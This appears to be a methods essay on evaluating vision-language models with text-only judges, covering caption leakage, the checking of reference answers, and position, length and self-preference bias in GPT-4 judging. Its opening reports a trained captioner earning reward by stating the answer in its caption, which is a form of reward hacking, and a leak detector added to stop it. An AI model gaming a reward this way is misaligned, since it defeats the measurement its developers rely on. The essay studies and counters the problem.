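A writer who has seen the request may simply answer it. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to write captions for particular questions. The same model, in a second role, answered the question with the help of the caption, and the caption earned a reward when the answers were right. The easiest way to earn it was to put the answer in the caption. Miao and colleagues therefore added a language model that reads the question and the caption and reports whether the caption gives the answer away. The reward is

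$$r = (1 - \ell)\,\bar{v}$$

where *ℓ* is 1 for a caption that leaks the answer and 0 otherwise, and *v̄* is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. A caption that leads to six right answers in eight attempts earns 0.75. One that states the answer and leads to eight out of eight earns nothing.

Tu and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by giving the captioner instructions that include "Do not answer the question, only describe what can be directly observed." This is also a good rule for human writers, but it needs some interpretation. When the request is about something visible, such as the colours of the Skittles, the observation is the answer, and a caption without it would be useless. The rule matters more when the answer requires an inference from what is visible. The skier's caption mentions burgundy trousers and white shoes and leaves the comparison to the reader. For the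 shop, a caption that follows the rule would mention "two portable wedge ramps at the entrance" without concluding that "a wheelchair user could get in easily."

A leaked conclusion does little harm if it is correct and beyond dispute, because the judge needs the right answer anyway. But when the conclusion is debatable, as it is for the shop, stating it in the caption makes the annotator's opinion the standard, and a model that reaches a different but defensible conclusion will lose. GPT-4 would probably repeat the same opinion in the reference, which would then look like independent support for it.

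Leakage also invalidates any measure of sufficiency, because a reader that copies the answer from the caption gets a perfect score however little of the picture the caption describes.

Interpretation can enter a caption less obviously, through words such as "cosy" or "angry", or through a person's name. If an item tests knowledge of historical events, a caption that names Martin Luther King Jr. removes the need to recognize him. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes an experiment in which captioners had to describe only visible characteristics "without interpretation or commentary", and to transcribe code and mathematics line by line. A caption that followed these rules strictly would leave VisIT-Bench's judge unable to tell whether a model had named the right man. It may be best to keep such facts in a separate field that only the judge receives. GPT-4 would then have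 to answer from the visible description alone, and if it failed, as it might well, a person would need to write the reference.

### Things that are hard to put into words

Captions lose some information even when the writer sees it and knows it matters. In CaptionQA, captions supported 88% of the answers about the type of scene in everyday photographs, but only 58% of those about relative positions, 52% about orientation and 45% about distance. On shopping images, they supported 75% of the answers about colour, 62% about matching styles and 58% about how a material looked. On documents, scores were 15 to 20 points higher for questions about content than for questions about structure.

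Captioners may also misjudge distances, so language isn't responsible for all of this. But GPT-5, which made few mistakes when it could see the images, lost 13.8 points on robot scenes when it had to rely on captions, compared with only 5 on shopping pages. The exact position of a handle or a hand often matters in robot scenes. Moving from short to detailed captions also helped less with these scenes, adding 6 to 34 points, compared with 41 to 56 for document structure and the text on shopping pages. The missing information is therefore probably not the kind that a captioner writes down. Miao and colleagues let their model look at the image again while answering, partly because complex geometric relations are difficult to convey fully in text.

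Notation can capture the layout of some images. One line of standard chess notation gives a complete position, and a writer can copy out a table row by row. Paper-folding diagrams, tangrams and house plans, all of which appear in VisIT-Bench, are harder to put into words. An easy test is to have a second person draw the layout from the caption and compare the drawing with the original. To check descriptions of style, two people can write captions independently. If one calls a painting "dreamlike" and the other "gloomy", neither caption is a safe basis for judging a third person's description of its mood.

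### True details that look invented

When an answer includes a claim that isn't in the caption, a text-only judge can't tell whether the model invented it or described something in the image that the caption writer left out, because the judge receives the same text in both cases.

*Describe Anything* (2025) documents how incomplete reference captions affected a model's score. The model described regions of videos, and a GPT judge compared its descriptions with reference captions to look for hallucinations, or made-up details. In one video, the model correctly described changes in a person's gesture and expression. The reference mentioned neither, so the judge, which couldn't see the video, counted them as hallucinations. *ALOHa* (2024), which presents an automatic hallucination measure for captions, lists a similar failure, in which an accurate phrase scored badly because the reference captions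 were incomplete. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) treats the problem as unsolved.

Suppose two models each make ten claims about a picture, and the caption supports six of each model's claims. Model A's other four claims are true, and model B's are invented. If the judge treats unsupported claims as inventions, it penalizes A for true details that the caption left out. If it ignores them, it doesn't penalize B for its inventions. No instruction to the judge will solve this, because the caption lacks the information needed to tell the two models apart.

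An instruction to the judge can still reduce the damage. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tells its judge to be strict about contradictions, but not to penalize extra details that are really in the image, even if the reference caption lacks them, and to mark uncertain cases as ambiguous. A judge without the image can't verify extra details, but it can distinguish a claim that contradicts the caption, such as the skier wearing blue trousers, from one that the caption doesn't cover, such as the skier wearing goggles.

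Writing captions for particular requests makes this problem somewhat worse, because a focused caption leaves out more of the scene. BLUEX's context captions were half as long as the blind ones and just as useful for answering exam questions, but they would let a judge confirm fewer of the incidental details in a chatty reply. The safest caption for judging gives the facts that the request needs, then a plain list of what else is in the picture.

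### Auditing a set of captions

It is better to check captions by using them in place of the images than by reading them for quality, since a fluent caption can omit the one fact that matters. The following procedure would suit a sample of about 100 items drawn from all the instruction families.

1. One person looks at the image and the request, without the caption, and lists the facts that a good answer has to get right. For the shop, the list covers the ramps and any step that remains.
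2. A text-only model answers the request with no caption. The items it gets right can't reveal anything about the captions. *CapRL* (2025) found that questions of this kind misled a captioner during training, because the reader answered them correctly even when the caption didn't match the image well. Training on 20,000 of them gave a score 1.1% lower than training on filtered questions.
3. The same model answers from the caption, with permission to reply that it can't tell. It should be a model that uses this permission. Given no caption, Qwen2.5-72B declined 92.61% of CaptionQA's questions. The reader should also stay the same for every caption in the set, as it does in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), so that a change in score reflects the captions.
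4. A second person answers from the image. Somebody then grades all three answers against the list of facts.
5. A third person splits the caption into single claims, checks each one against the image, and marks any that state a conclusion instead of an observation.
6. Several vision-language models answer the request from the image. The auditor lists what they claim about the picture, sets aside the claims that the caption confirms or contradicts, and checks the rest against the image.

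The answers from steps 2 to 4 point to different faults:

| No caption | Caption | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | the request doesn't need the image |
| wrong | right | right | the caption is sufficient, or it leaks the answer |
| wrong | "can't tell" | right | the caption omits a fact |
| wrong | wrong | right | the caption has an error, or a misleading gap |
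| wrong | right | wrong | the caption leaks the answer, or its writer knew something the second person didn't |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | the request is unclear or too hard |

A poem or a song title is "right" if it is consistent with the listed facts and uses the ones that the request depends on.

In a hypothetical set of 100 items, all of which the second person answered correctly from the image, the text-only model gets 18 right with no caption. Of the other 82, it gets 60 right from the caption, declines 13 and gets 9 wrong. The first 18 should not count, because the model didn't need a caption to answer them. If step 5 finds that 6 of the 60 captions state the answer, 54 of the 82 captions are sufficient without leaking, or 66%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Counting all 100 items and ignoring leaks would give 78%.

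Step 6 may show that the captions need a fuller inventory of the scene, even if every one of them passed the earlier steps. If the models' answers contain 200 claims that the captions neither confirm nor contradict, and 150 of those claims are true, a judge that treats them all as inventions will be wrong about three quarters of them.

Most repairs are straightforward. The writer adds the missing fact, corrects the error, or replaces the conclusion with the observations behind it. A different reader then tries the new version, since a person who has seen the image or the old caption can't easily forget it. If a caption still fails after two or three careful attempts, the content is probably hard to describe in words, and the designer can give that item to a judge that sees the image or drop it.

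## Producing and checking reference answers

GPT-4 wrote VisIT-Bench's reference answers from the captions. Bitton and colleagues gave it each caption and request in a short prompt, asking for a brief response and allowing a short explanation. Crowdworkers then checked the draft against the image and request and marked it right or wrong. If it was wrong, they decided whether the error came from missing detail in the caption or from GPT-4 itself. Bitton and colleagues dropped the item in either case.

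One rejected draft gave a wrong answer to a question about a chess position. Deleting the draft also meant losing the picture, the request and the caption, which may all have been fine. A decent chess player could probably have supplied the right answer in a few minutes.

### How many drafts passed

Of the 678 drafts, about 100 were for multi-image items. Applying the paper's percentages gives these counts:

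| | Single-image | Multi-image | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 578 | 100 | 678 |
| Accepted | 529 (91.5%) | 63 (63.0%) | 592 (87.3%) |
| GPT-4 at fault | 22 (3.8%) | 30 (30.0%) | 52 (7.7%) |
| Caption at fault | 21 (3.6%) | 6 (6.0%) | 27 (4.0%) |

About seven rejected drafts fall under neither cause.

With several images, captions were at fault slightly more often than with one, but GPT-4 was at fault eight times as often. The two causes may be harder to separate than the table suggests, because each image in a multi-image item has its own caption. If neither caption mentions the detail that differs between two images, GPT-4 will miss it, and an annotator could reasonably blame either the captions or the answer.

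### What "human-verified" means

The annotators could only accept or reject a draft, so a dull poem about the right scene passed as easily as a good one. (They also looked for offensive, unsound or harmful advice, and found none.)

The reference isn't necessarily the best answer. When people compared it with replies from LlamaAdapter-v2, a small open model, they preferred the model's reply in 27.4% of 259 judgements. They had to pick a winner even when the two were equally good, so some of those choices, but probably not all, were arbitrary. Other answers can also be right, such as the many possible song titles for the jeep.

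### The items that GPT-4 failed

GPT-4's success rate was 87.3% before the deletions, which left only requests for which it had an accepted answer. A model compared with the "GPT-4 reference" is therefore compared only with GPT-4's successes. GPT-4 also had a human-written caption, while the other models had to work from the image.

The deletions matter much more for multi-image requests than for single-image ones. Suppose a strong model would answer 90% of the kept items and 60% of the dropped ones correctly, and a weak model 80% and 10%. The gap between them on the kept items is 10 points. With the dropped items restored, it would be about 13 points on single-image requests and 25 on multi-image requests.

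The single-image part of VisIT-Bench lost few items because GPT-4 was working from captions written by people, which made the requests easy. The multi-image part lost 30% of its items because GPT-4 got them wrong, and those items would probably have separated later models best. The remaining requests are ones that a text-only model of 2023 could carry out with a good caption.

This reasoning assumes that a drafting model fails mostly on the hardest items, and some evidence supports that assumption. The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* has four questions about each of 540 images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and draft answers, and human reviewers corrected wrong answers instead of deleting the items. They changed between 11.7% and 21.9% of the answers for the three kinds of question that built on an existing one, and 42.8% for questions written from the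 image alone. The image-only questions were also the hardest kind for all eleven models tested. Deleting the items with wrong answers would have left 309 of these 540 questions, compared with 477 of the kind with the fewest corrections. However, some of the corrections may reflect badly posed questions rather than difficult ones.

### Checking instead of writing

Bitton and colleagues had annotators check answers rather than write them from scratch because earlier work had shown promising results when people and models worked together. They cite *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021). That paper is about written explanations, so it only indirectly supports using the method for answers about pictures.

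More recently, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled from scratch the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It found that a language model alone did better than crowd annotators who lacked substantial training or expertise, and that people and a model together did better than either. Naming the objects in a photograph is much simpler than planning a home renovation, but the result still favours checking when the alternative is an untrained crowd.

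Having a model write the references also saves time, because people can read a poem faster than they can write one. A single prompt produces references of similar length and form, whereas crowdworkers would differ in how much they explained. The drawback is that every reference is in one model's style, and a judge from the same model family may give higher scores to answers in that style.

The most serious objection is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators. In the main part of the experiment, five people labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators did not see its suggestions and 81 to 87% when they did, depending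 on how the suggestions appeared on the screen.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's F1 score, even though its own labels stayed the same. The score, which combines missed and false labels into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.47 against the labels that people chose unaided and 0.79 against the labels they chose with GPT-4's help. People took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

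Several checkers don't solve this problem if they all see the same draft, and a benchmark designer could easily mistake their agreement for reliability. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

These labels were subjective, and a suggested answer is less likely to sway someone counting ramps than someone naming the theme of a conversation. The risk for VisIT-Bench is probably greatest with questions of judgement, such as whether a wheelchair user could easily enter the shop. A checker who would have answered no may accept a sensible paragraph that ends in yes.

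### How many errors people miss

Even when a question has a definite right answer, people miss many errors in fluent text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who trusted well-organized answers, filled in missing steps and explained away contradictions. They often skimmed for keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested how well PhD-level specialists check claims in model-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers already knew the status of 143 of the claims, of which 120 contained a planted error and 23 were sound. The specialists judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%). They therefore caught between 53% of the planted errors, if they were right about every sound claim, and 73%, if they were wrong about every sound claim. Most answers about a photograph should be easier to check than a research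 claim, which can take hours, but these were motivated experts who knew that the batches contained hidden tests.

Careful review by several people can also miss many faults. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82. Even if every other task is sound, 16% of the whole set is faulty.

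Two broader checks give similar figures. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports on a sample of 100 labels describing how research papers had annotated their data, 26% of which were still wrong after human quality control. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had a Claude model audit 168 benchmarks. The model reported major faults, such as an ambiguous request or a wrong answer, in 24.7% of 8,330 multimodal tasks. Human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. The true rate for multimodal tasks may therefore be closer to a fifth, unless the model also missed many faults.

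The benchmark with Gemini's questions may have the same problem. Reviewers left 57.2% of Gemini's draft answers to the hardest questions unchanged, but Gemini later scored only 35.9% on those questions. The reviewers may have let some wrong answers through, but it's also possible that Gemini failed to reproduce its own correct answers or that the automatic marking was too strict.

For VisIT-Bench, the number of undetected errors depends on how many the annotators caught. If they rejected *R* drafts, all of them wrong, and caught a share *d* of the wrong drafts, the number they missed is

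$$U = R\,\frac{1-d}{d}$$

The checkers rejected 86 drafts. If they caught 90% of the wrong drafts, about 10 of the 592 references are wrong. If they caught 60%, about 57 are wrong, or nearly one in ten. The error rate would then be much higher for multi-image items, with about 25 of 63 references wrong. We can't tell from the yields alone which catch rate is closer to the truth, because a low rejection rate can mean good drafts or inattentive checkers.

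### Vibe-Eval's written references

Padlewski, Bain and colleagues (2024) instead wrote all the reference answers themselves for *Vibe-Eval*, which the AI company Reka published in May 2024. They also wrote its 269 prompts, mostly about their own photographs and screenshots. Each prompt and answer then went through two rounds of independent review. The instructions were to write prompts with an objectively correct answer, ideally ones that an expert could complete within a minute, and to include the reasoning in the references. Asking for objectively correct answers excluded prompts for poems and song titles, which partly explains why writing the references was manageable.

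The human-written references still contained mistakes. The reviews caught many, but the team found others only when reading the models' results. One prompt asks for a ranking of the methods in a graph, and the published reference calls the "visual" method "the audio method". It also ranks chance first, while three leading models of the time ranked it last. The graph may really show that, but a reference that ranks guessing above every method is worth rechecking.

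The 169 prompts in the normal set could be of any difficulty, but the 100 in the hard set had to be ones that Reka Core, the company's strongest model, failed at least partly. This selection hurt Core. It is the reverse of VisIT-Bench's, which helped GPT-4. On the normal set, Core scored 62.8% and Reka Flash, a smaller model from the same company, scored 59.9%. On the hard set, Core scored 38.2% and Flash scored 39.2%. Human preferences shifted more. Core and Flash were nearly level on the normal set, but their Elo ratings on the hard set imply that Flash would win about 60% of the time.

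Selecting items that models fail also collects faulty items, as Yuan and colleagues' results suggested, because a right answer counts as a failure when the reference is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, where later relabelling shows which of the original labels are wrong. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of images overall, 28% of those that one ordinary classifier failed, and 61% of those that 66 classifiers all failed. A mislabelled image was roughly 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be counted as a failure for all 66. Vibe-Eval's hard set was filtered with only one model and then reviewed twice, so there is no reason to expect an error rate anywhere near 61%, but hard items clearly need more checking than ordinary ones.

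Reka Core also served as the automatic judge. It compared each answer with the reference and gave it a mark from 1 to 5. Padlewski and colleagues checked how often it preferred the same answer as ordinary annotators did and, on the hard set, as a group of technical experts did:

| Who agrees with whom | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge and ordinary annotators | 94.2% | 97.2% |
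| Automatic judge and experts | not tested | 99.8% |
| Ordinary annotators and experts | not tested | 96.6% |

These figures exclude every comparison in which the judge or the experts gave no clear preference. On the hard set, that was 80.9% of comparisons for the judge and 74.2% for the experts. The 99.8% therefore covers at most 19% of the comparisons, and only about 5% if the judge's ties were independent of the experts'. The experts also rated nearly all the models harshly, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V stood out.

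The judge and the ordinary annotators both saw the reference. Padlewski and colleagues noticed that annotators relied on it too much for hard prompts, many of which took a long time or required special knowledge. When a reference is wrong, the judge and the annotators can easily agree on the wrong winner, so high agreement is not evidence that the references are right.

### A checking protocol

The evidence supports keeping a model's draft but changing how people check it. Before seeing the draft, a checker should look at the image and the request and write a short answer or, for a poem or a song title, list the facts that the poem or title has to respect. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which presents a multilingual set of labelled texts, uses this order to limit anchoring.

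Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it works to have checkers give their own verdict before seeing a model's. When the specialists in their study were right and the model was wrong, they gave way in only 4 of 23 cases. They accepted the model's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and it was right. The caption should also stay hidden until the checker has reached a verdict, because if the model copied an error from the caption, the caption would seem to confirm the model's answer independently.

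Two people should check every draft without knowing each other's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, followed this procedure for all 1,000 of its items. The third person should examine the error that one checker reported rather than simply cast another vote. If each checker independently catches 60% of wrong drafts, at least one of the two will notice 84% of them, while a majority vote among three such checkers would catch only 65%. In practice, the second checker will add less than this, because the same fluent draft can mislead both. At least one checker should also know the subject, such as chess when the question is about a chess position.

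Designers can measure how many errors checkers catch by planting some. The designer takes some sound answers, changes one fact in each, such as "two ramps" to "one ramp", and mixes them in with the real drafts. This takes little expertise, since the designer only has to confirm that the change made the answer wrong. The designer should also include some known sound answers and report missed errors and false alarms separately. In Huang and colleagues' test, which had 120 false claims and 23 sound ones, a checker who rejected everything would have scored 84%. If checkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%, give or take 11 points. At that rate, 86 rejected drafts would imply about 22 undetected errors.

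A newer model that can see the image, preferably from a different developer, can look for errors that people overlooked. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic mistakes, two models marked possible errors, and an error counted only if both human annotators agreed. Under a rule like this, a model can flag an error such as a miscounted ramp, but people decide whether to change the reference.

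Benchmark builders should try to repair a rejected draft answer before they consider deleting the item. For the chess item, a chess player writes the correct answer, and two people who haven't seen the old one check it. The benchmark should record who wrote each reference, because mixing human and model answers may affect how a judge compares them with others. Deleting an item makes sense when careful checkers can't agree on what counts as a good answer, even after someone has reworded the request.

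Later rounds of correction can take a modest share of experts' time. Huang and colleagues' three rounds of auditing took 34.5% of the total expert time and raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 60.8% to 90.9%. They publish the benchmark in numbered versions, so that each score is tied to a particular set of answers, and plan a new expert review whenever changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts. For VisIT-Bench, the same threshold would be about 30 references.

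After running several models on the benchmark, the designer should recheck the items that all the strong ones fail, along with a random sample of those they pass. Rechecking only the failures can raise scores but never lower them, because it misses wrong references that the models happen to match.

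## Judging from a written description

Once a request has a caption and an accepted answer, a text-only judge can compare any number of new answers to that request without further human work. By 25 September 2023, Bitton and colleagues had collected 31,735 comparisons from GPT-4. With five human votes per comparison, the same set would have taken nearly 159,000 human judgements.

### What GPT-4 receives

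The prompt opens with standing instructions that name GPT-4 "ImageTaskEvaluationGPT" and tell it to consider "correctness, relevance, fluency, specificity, etc." A user message then asks it to compare the answers step by step and end with a fixed sentence declaring A or B better. The next message is a short reply that accepts the task and asks for the material, which Bitton and colleagues wrote but present as GPT-4's. Language models tend to continue a conversation as it has gone so far, so this reply probably makes GPT-4 more likely to cooperate. The filled-in form with the caption and the answers comes last.

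GPT-4 has to write out its comparison before its verdict so that the verdict can draw on it. A language model writes its text in order, so reasons written after a verdict can only justify it. The written reasoning also helps a person find out what went wrong in a bad verdict, although it may not be the real cause of GPT-4's choice.

### Why "no" loses

For the question about the skier's trousers, GPT-4 first lists the burgundy trousers and white shoes from the caption. It then finds that both replies correctly say the colours differ. It describes "no" as concise and straightforward but lacking detail, while the longer reply names both colours. Finally, it finds both replies fluent and grammatical. The replies are equally accurate and fluent, so the longer one is chosen for its detail.

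The user asked a yes-or-no question, and half of the longer reply repeats it. Some people would still prefer the longer reply, since it lets them check the answer. But a model that always replies in full sentences will score higher than an equally accurate model that replies in single words, so it will appear to understand images better.

A judge doesn't always prefer the more detailed reply. In the item about the bus with its stop sign folded away, both replies were wrong. One gave the sign as the reason people must stop, and the other was just "yes". GPT-4 rated the first as more specific and fluent, but marked it down for misreading the description and rated "yes" slightly better overall. An explanation gives a judge more to find fault with, but the one-word reply hardly deserved to win, since it must rest on the same mistake or on a guess.

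### Unclear verdicts and ties

GPT-4 also failed to end its verdict on the bus with the required sentence, so a program looking for that sentence would have found no winner. Bitton and colleagues send such cases to ChatGPT with a different prompt that has two examples and asks only for the final choice of A, B or "Unknown". If ChatGPT can't find a winner either, the result is a tie, as it was for the two wrong answers about the map of the colonies.

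GPT-4 returned ties in 10 to 15% of cases. The human voters had to pick a winner, so Bitton and colleagues settled each GPT-4 tie at random before comparing its choices with theirs. This somewhat understates how often GPT-4 agreed with the voters when it did choose. If 10% of the comparisons in a test end in ties, about half of those will match the human choice by chance. An overall agreement of 93% would then mean that GPT-4 agreed with the voters in about 98% of the cases it decided.

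### Judging each pair in both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts its usual size at 5 to 15%, which is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 requests. On 80 of them, it picks the same answer in either order, choosing each model 40 times. On the other 20, it picks whichever answer comes first. If X's answer always comes first, X wins by 60 to 40, though the models are equally good. Putting the answers in random order removes the advantage on average, but luck can still shift the result by four or five wins. Judging every pair in both orders gives 40 wins each and 20 split verdicts. The designer can then count the split verdicts as ties and use their number to gauge the position bias.

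VisIT-Bench runs each comparison in both orders, so its 31,735 comparisons took at least 63,470 calls to GPT-4. Bitton and colleagues don't report how often the two orders produced different winners, or how they combined conflicting verdicts.

### Agreement with five voters

To validate the judge, Bitton and colleagues used 690 pairs of model answers, each with votes from five crowdworkers:

| Votes | Pairs | Share of voters in the majority |
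|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 336 | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 200 | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 154 | 60% |
| All | 690 | 85% |

The 85% in the last row is a useful yardstick for the judge, because it shows how often a single person sides with the majority:

$$\frac{336 \times 5 + 200 \times 4 + 154 \times 3}{690 \times 5} = \frac{2942}{3450} \approx 0.85$$

The 85% figure slightly overstates how often voters agree with one another, since each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people flipping coins would score 69% on this measure. Comparing each voter with only the other four, and counting an even split as half, gives 79%. GPT-4 has no vote in the majority, so a fair target for it is between 79% and 85%.

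GPT-4 agreed with the voters on 93% of the 336 unanimous pairs, so it contradicted all five voters about 24 times. BERTScore, the next best measure, did so about 67 times. To reach the target range over all 690 pairs, GPT-4 would also have to match the majority on 65 to 78% of the pairs that divided the voters. The voters' disagreements are partly a matter of taste, so a mismatch on those pairs is weaker evidence against the judge.

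Both answers in each of these pairs came from the models under test, so the 93% doesn't cover comparisons with the reference, in which GPT-4 judges its own writing.

### Why showing the reference didn't help

GPT-4 judged slightly worse when it had an accepted answer to consult, most likely because the reference contained almost nothing new. GPT-4 had written the reference from the same caption that the judge received, so the judge could usually work out the same answer. The reference added only a person's confirmation that the answer was right. That confirmation would be most valuable on requests that GPT-4 tends to get wrong, but Bitton and colleagues had removed most of those when they deleted the items with rejected drafts.

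A reference can also lead the judge to favor answers that resemble it, which would be a poor guide for an open-ended request such as a song title. The reference-backed prompt is meant to prevent this and contains a reminder to GPT-4 that some requests are open-ended and that a good response may differ from the reference. In the item about the burnt pizza, GPT-4 first compared both replies with the reference, which explained the compliment as sarcasm. It then chose the reply that mentioned the charring over the one that took the compliment at face value. The chosen reply also missed the sarcasm, but it was closer to the reference.

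References should help more when they contain knowledge that the judge lacks, such as a chess player's solution to a chess problem.

### TouchStone

Alibaba researchers tested another text-only judge a few weeks later in *TouchStone* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 908 questions covering 27 subtasks in five categories: recognition (44.1% of the questions), comprehension (29.6%), basic description (15.3%), storytelling (7.4%) and the analysis of several images (3.6%).

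For Bai and colleagues' benchmark, people wrote and checked a detailed description of each image, without tailoring it to a question. As in LLaVA-Bench, text-only GPT-4 answered each question from the description, then marked its own answer and the tested model's from 1 to 10. It marked them again in reverse order, and Bai and colleagues averaged each answer's two marks. If being shown first adds half a mark, each answer gets that bonus once, so the difference between their averages is unaffected.

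GPT-4 has to give the two marks before its explanation, the reverse of VisIT-Bench's order, so the explanation can't influence the marks. The prompt also instructs it to avoid bias and ignore the order of the answers, but the researchers evidently didn't rely on this, since they swapped the answers anyway.

One question is how to cut a piece of beef. According to the description, labels on the picture mark the direction of the grain and show the cut running across it. A one-sentence answer saying this scored 8. A much longer answer about portion sizes scored 5, partly because it mentioned a ruler that wasn't in the description.

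To compare GPT-4's ratings with people's, the researchers took the answers of InstructBLIP, LLaVA and Qwen-VL to 200 questions. Three people rated each of the 600 answers, and a fourth helped settle disagreements. GPT-4 agreed with the resulting majority 72.2% of the time, and the human ratings were 78.4% consistent.

The human figure may be a low standard, which would make the 6.2-point gap less impressive than it looks. If the majority includes each person's own vote and there were only two options, three people flipping coins would score 75% on average. The 72.2% also can't be compared with VisIT-Bench's 93%, because TouchStone's sample includes answers that people disagreed about.

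In TouchStone, the judge agreed with people less on better models. Agreement was lowest for Alibaba's Qwen-VL, which had the highest score, 645.2. Bai and colleagues conclude that better models need a stronger judge. Weak models are easy to judge from a description. Asked for a poem about a flowering branch, for example, InstructBLIP wrote "a close up of a branch with flowers on it". Better answers differ in subtler ways, and a judge that can't see the image will often miss the differences. VisIT-Bench's 93% comes from models of the same generation as InstructBLIP and LLaVA, so it would probably be too high for current models.

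### Length bias

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. TouchStone's prompt encourages this bias by listing comprehensiveness among its four criteria. Neither InstructBLIP nor LlamaAdapter-v2 wrote the requested poem, but InstructBLIP's line about the branch got 2.5 and LlamaAdapter-v2's paragraph about white blossoms and swaying branches got 5. The paragraph describes more of the scene, so it may deserve a somewhat higher mark, but double seems generous for an answer that also isn't a poem.

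People also somewhat prefer longer answers. In the VisIT-Bench pairs where voters were unanimous, they chose the longer answer 60% of the time, and it was probably often the better one. A judge that matches this rate is no more biased toward length than the voters, but one that picks the longer answer in 75% of these pairs gives length more weight than they do, even if it agrees with them well overall.

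A designer can test for length bias more directly by taking 100 accepted answers, adding a sentence to each that repeats something already there, and asking the judge to compare the two versions in both orders. Both versions contain the same facts, so a judge that prefers the longer one in 70 of the 100 pairs is rewarding length.

The wording of the prompt can reverse the effect. Bai and colleagues also had models describe images and asked GPT-4 to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of each description was absent from the human annotation. InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL got the best scores of the seven models, 519 and 504.5, while the other five ranged from 649 to 835.5 (lower is better). Bai and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers, which give a model fewer chances to invent details. A judge that can't see the image may also count true details as inventions if the annotation omits them, and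 long answers contain more such details. InstructBLIP's brevity therefore helped it on this measure, though it hurt its overall quality rating from the same judge.

### Does GPT-4 favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers that resemble its own. VisIT-Bench is a good place to look for it because GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged whether other models' answers were better. Bitton and colleagues published win rates against the reference from both human voters and GPT-4. The last column of the table below shows what the human win rates would be if GPT-4's were correct and a fifth of the human votes were coin flips.

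| Model | Human voters | GPT-4 | Change | GPT-4's rate with 20% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaAdapter-v2 | 27.4% | 14.1% | −13.3 | 21.3% |
| LLaVA | 26.2% | 18.5% | −7.7 | 24.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 15.8% | +0.9 | 22.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.7% | 3.4% | −11.4 | 12.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 14.1% | +1.8 | 21.3% |
| PandaGPT | 10.5% | 2.7% | −7.8 | 12.2% |

Four of the six models did clearly worse with GPT-4 as the judge. Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be biased toward answers like those it would write, and they warn that this could give models trained on its output an unfair advantage.

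Random human choices offer another explanation, since voters couldn't declare a tie and some may have been careless. If a share *c* of votes are coin flips and the true win rate is *g*, the observed rate is

$$h = (1 - c)\,g + \frac{c}{2}$$

Random votes pull every rate towards 50%, and the lowest rates move furthest. If 20% of votes were random, MiniGPT-4's rate would rise from 3.4% to 12.7% even if GPT-4 had no bias. That much randomness is plausible, because two randomly chosen voters agreed on only 75% of the 690 pairs in the validation test. If chance caused all the disagreement, each voter would have to choose at random about 29% of the time.

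Coin flips account fairly well for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and PandaGPT, where the last column is within about two points of the human rate, but they explain only about half of LlamaAdapter-v2's drop. For mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP, they predict human rates eight or nine points higher than the actual rates. Self-preference doesn't explain these two models well either, since it should have lowered their rates too, particularly InstructBLIP's, because its terse replies are especially unlike GPT-4's usual prose.

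The human rates are also imprecise. InstructBLIP's rate is based on 194 votes, but each comparison received five votes, so they cover only about 39 requests. If voters mostly agreed, the margin of error is about ten points, and InstructBLIP's small rise may be due to chance. MiniGPT-4's drop is too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

The handling of ties probably contributed too. The single-image reference took part in 5,880 comparisons judged by GPT-4, but the published win rates cover only 5,580. The missing 300 are probably ties. Counting each as half a win would raise LlamaAdapter-v2's rate from 14.1% to about 17% and LLaVA's from 18.5% to about 22%, which would close nearly half of LLaVA's gap.

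GPT-4 also lacked the image, so unlike a person it couldn't give LLaVA credit for a true detail that the caption omits. This would lower the scores of wordy models but not InstructBLIP's, which matches the results. But it should also have lowered the score of mPLUG-Owl, which had the second-worst score for invented content in TouchStone.

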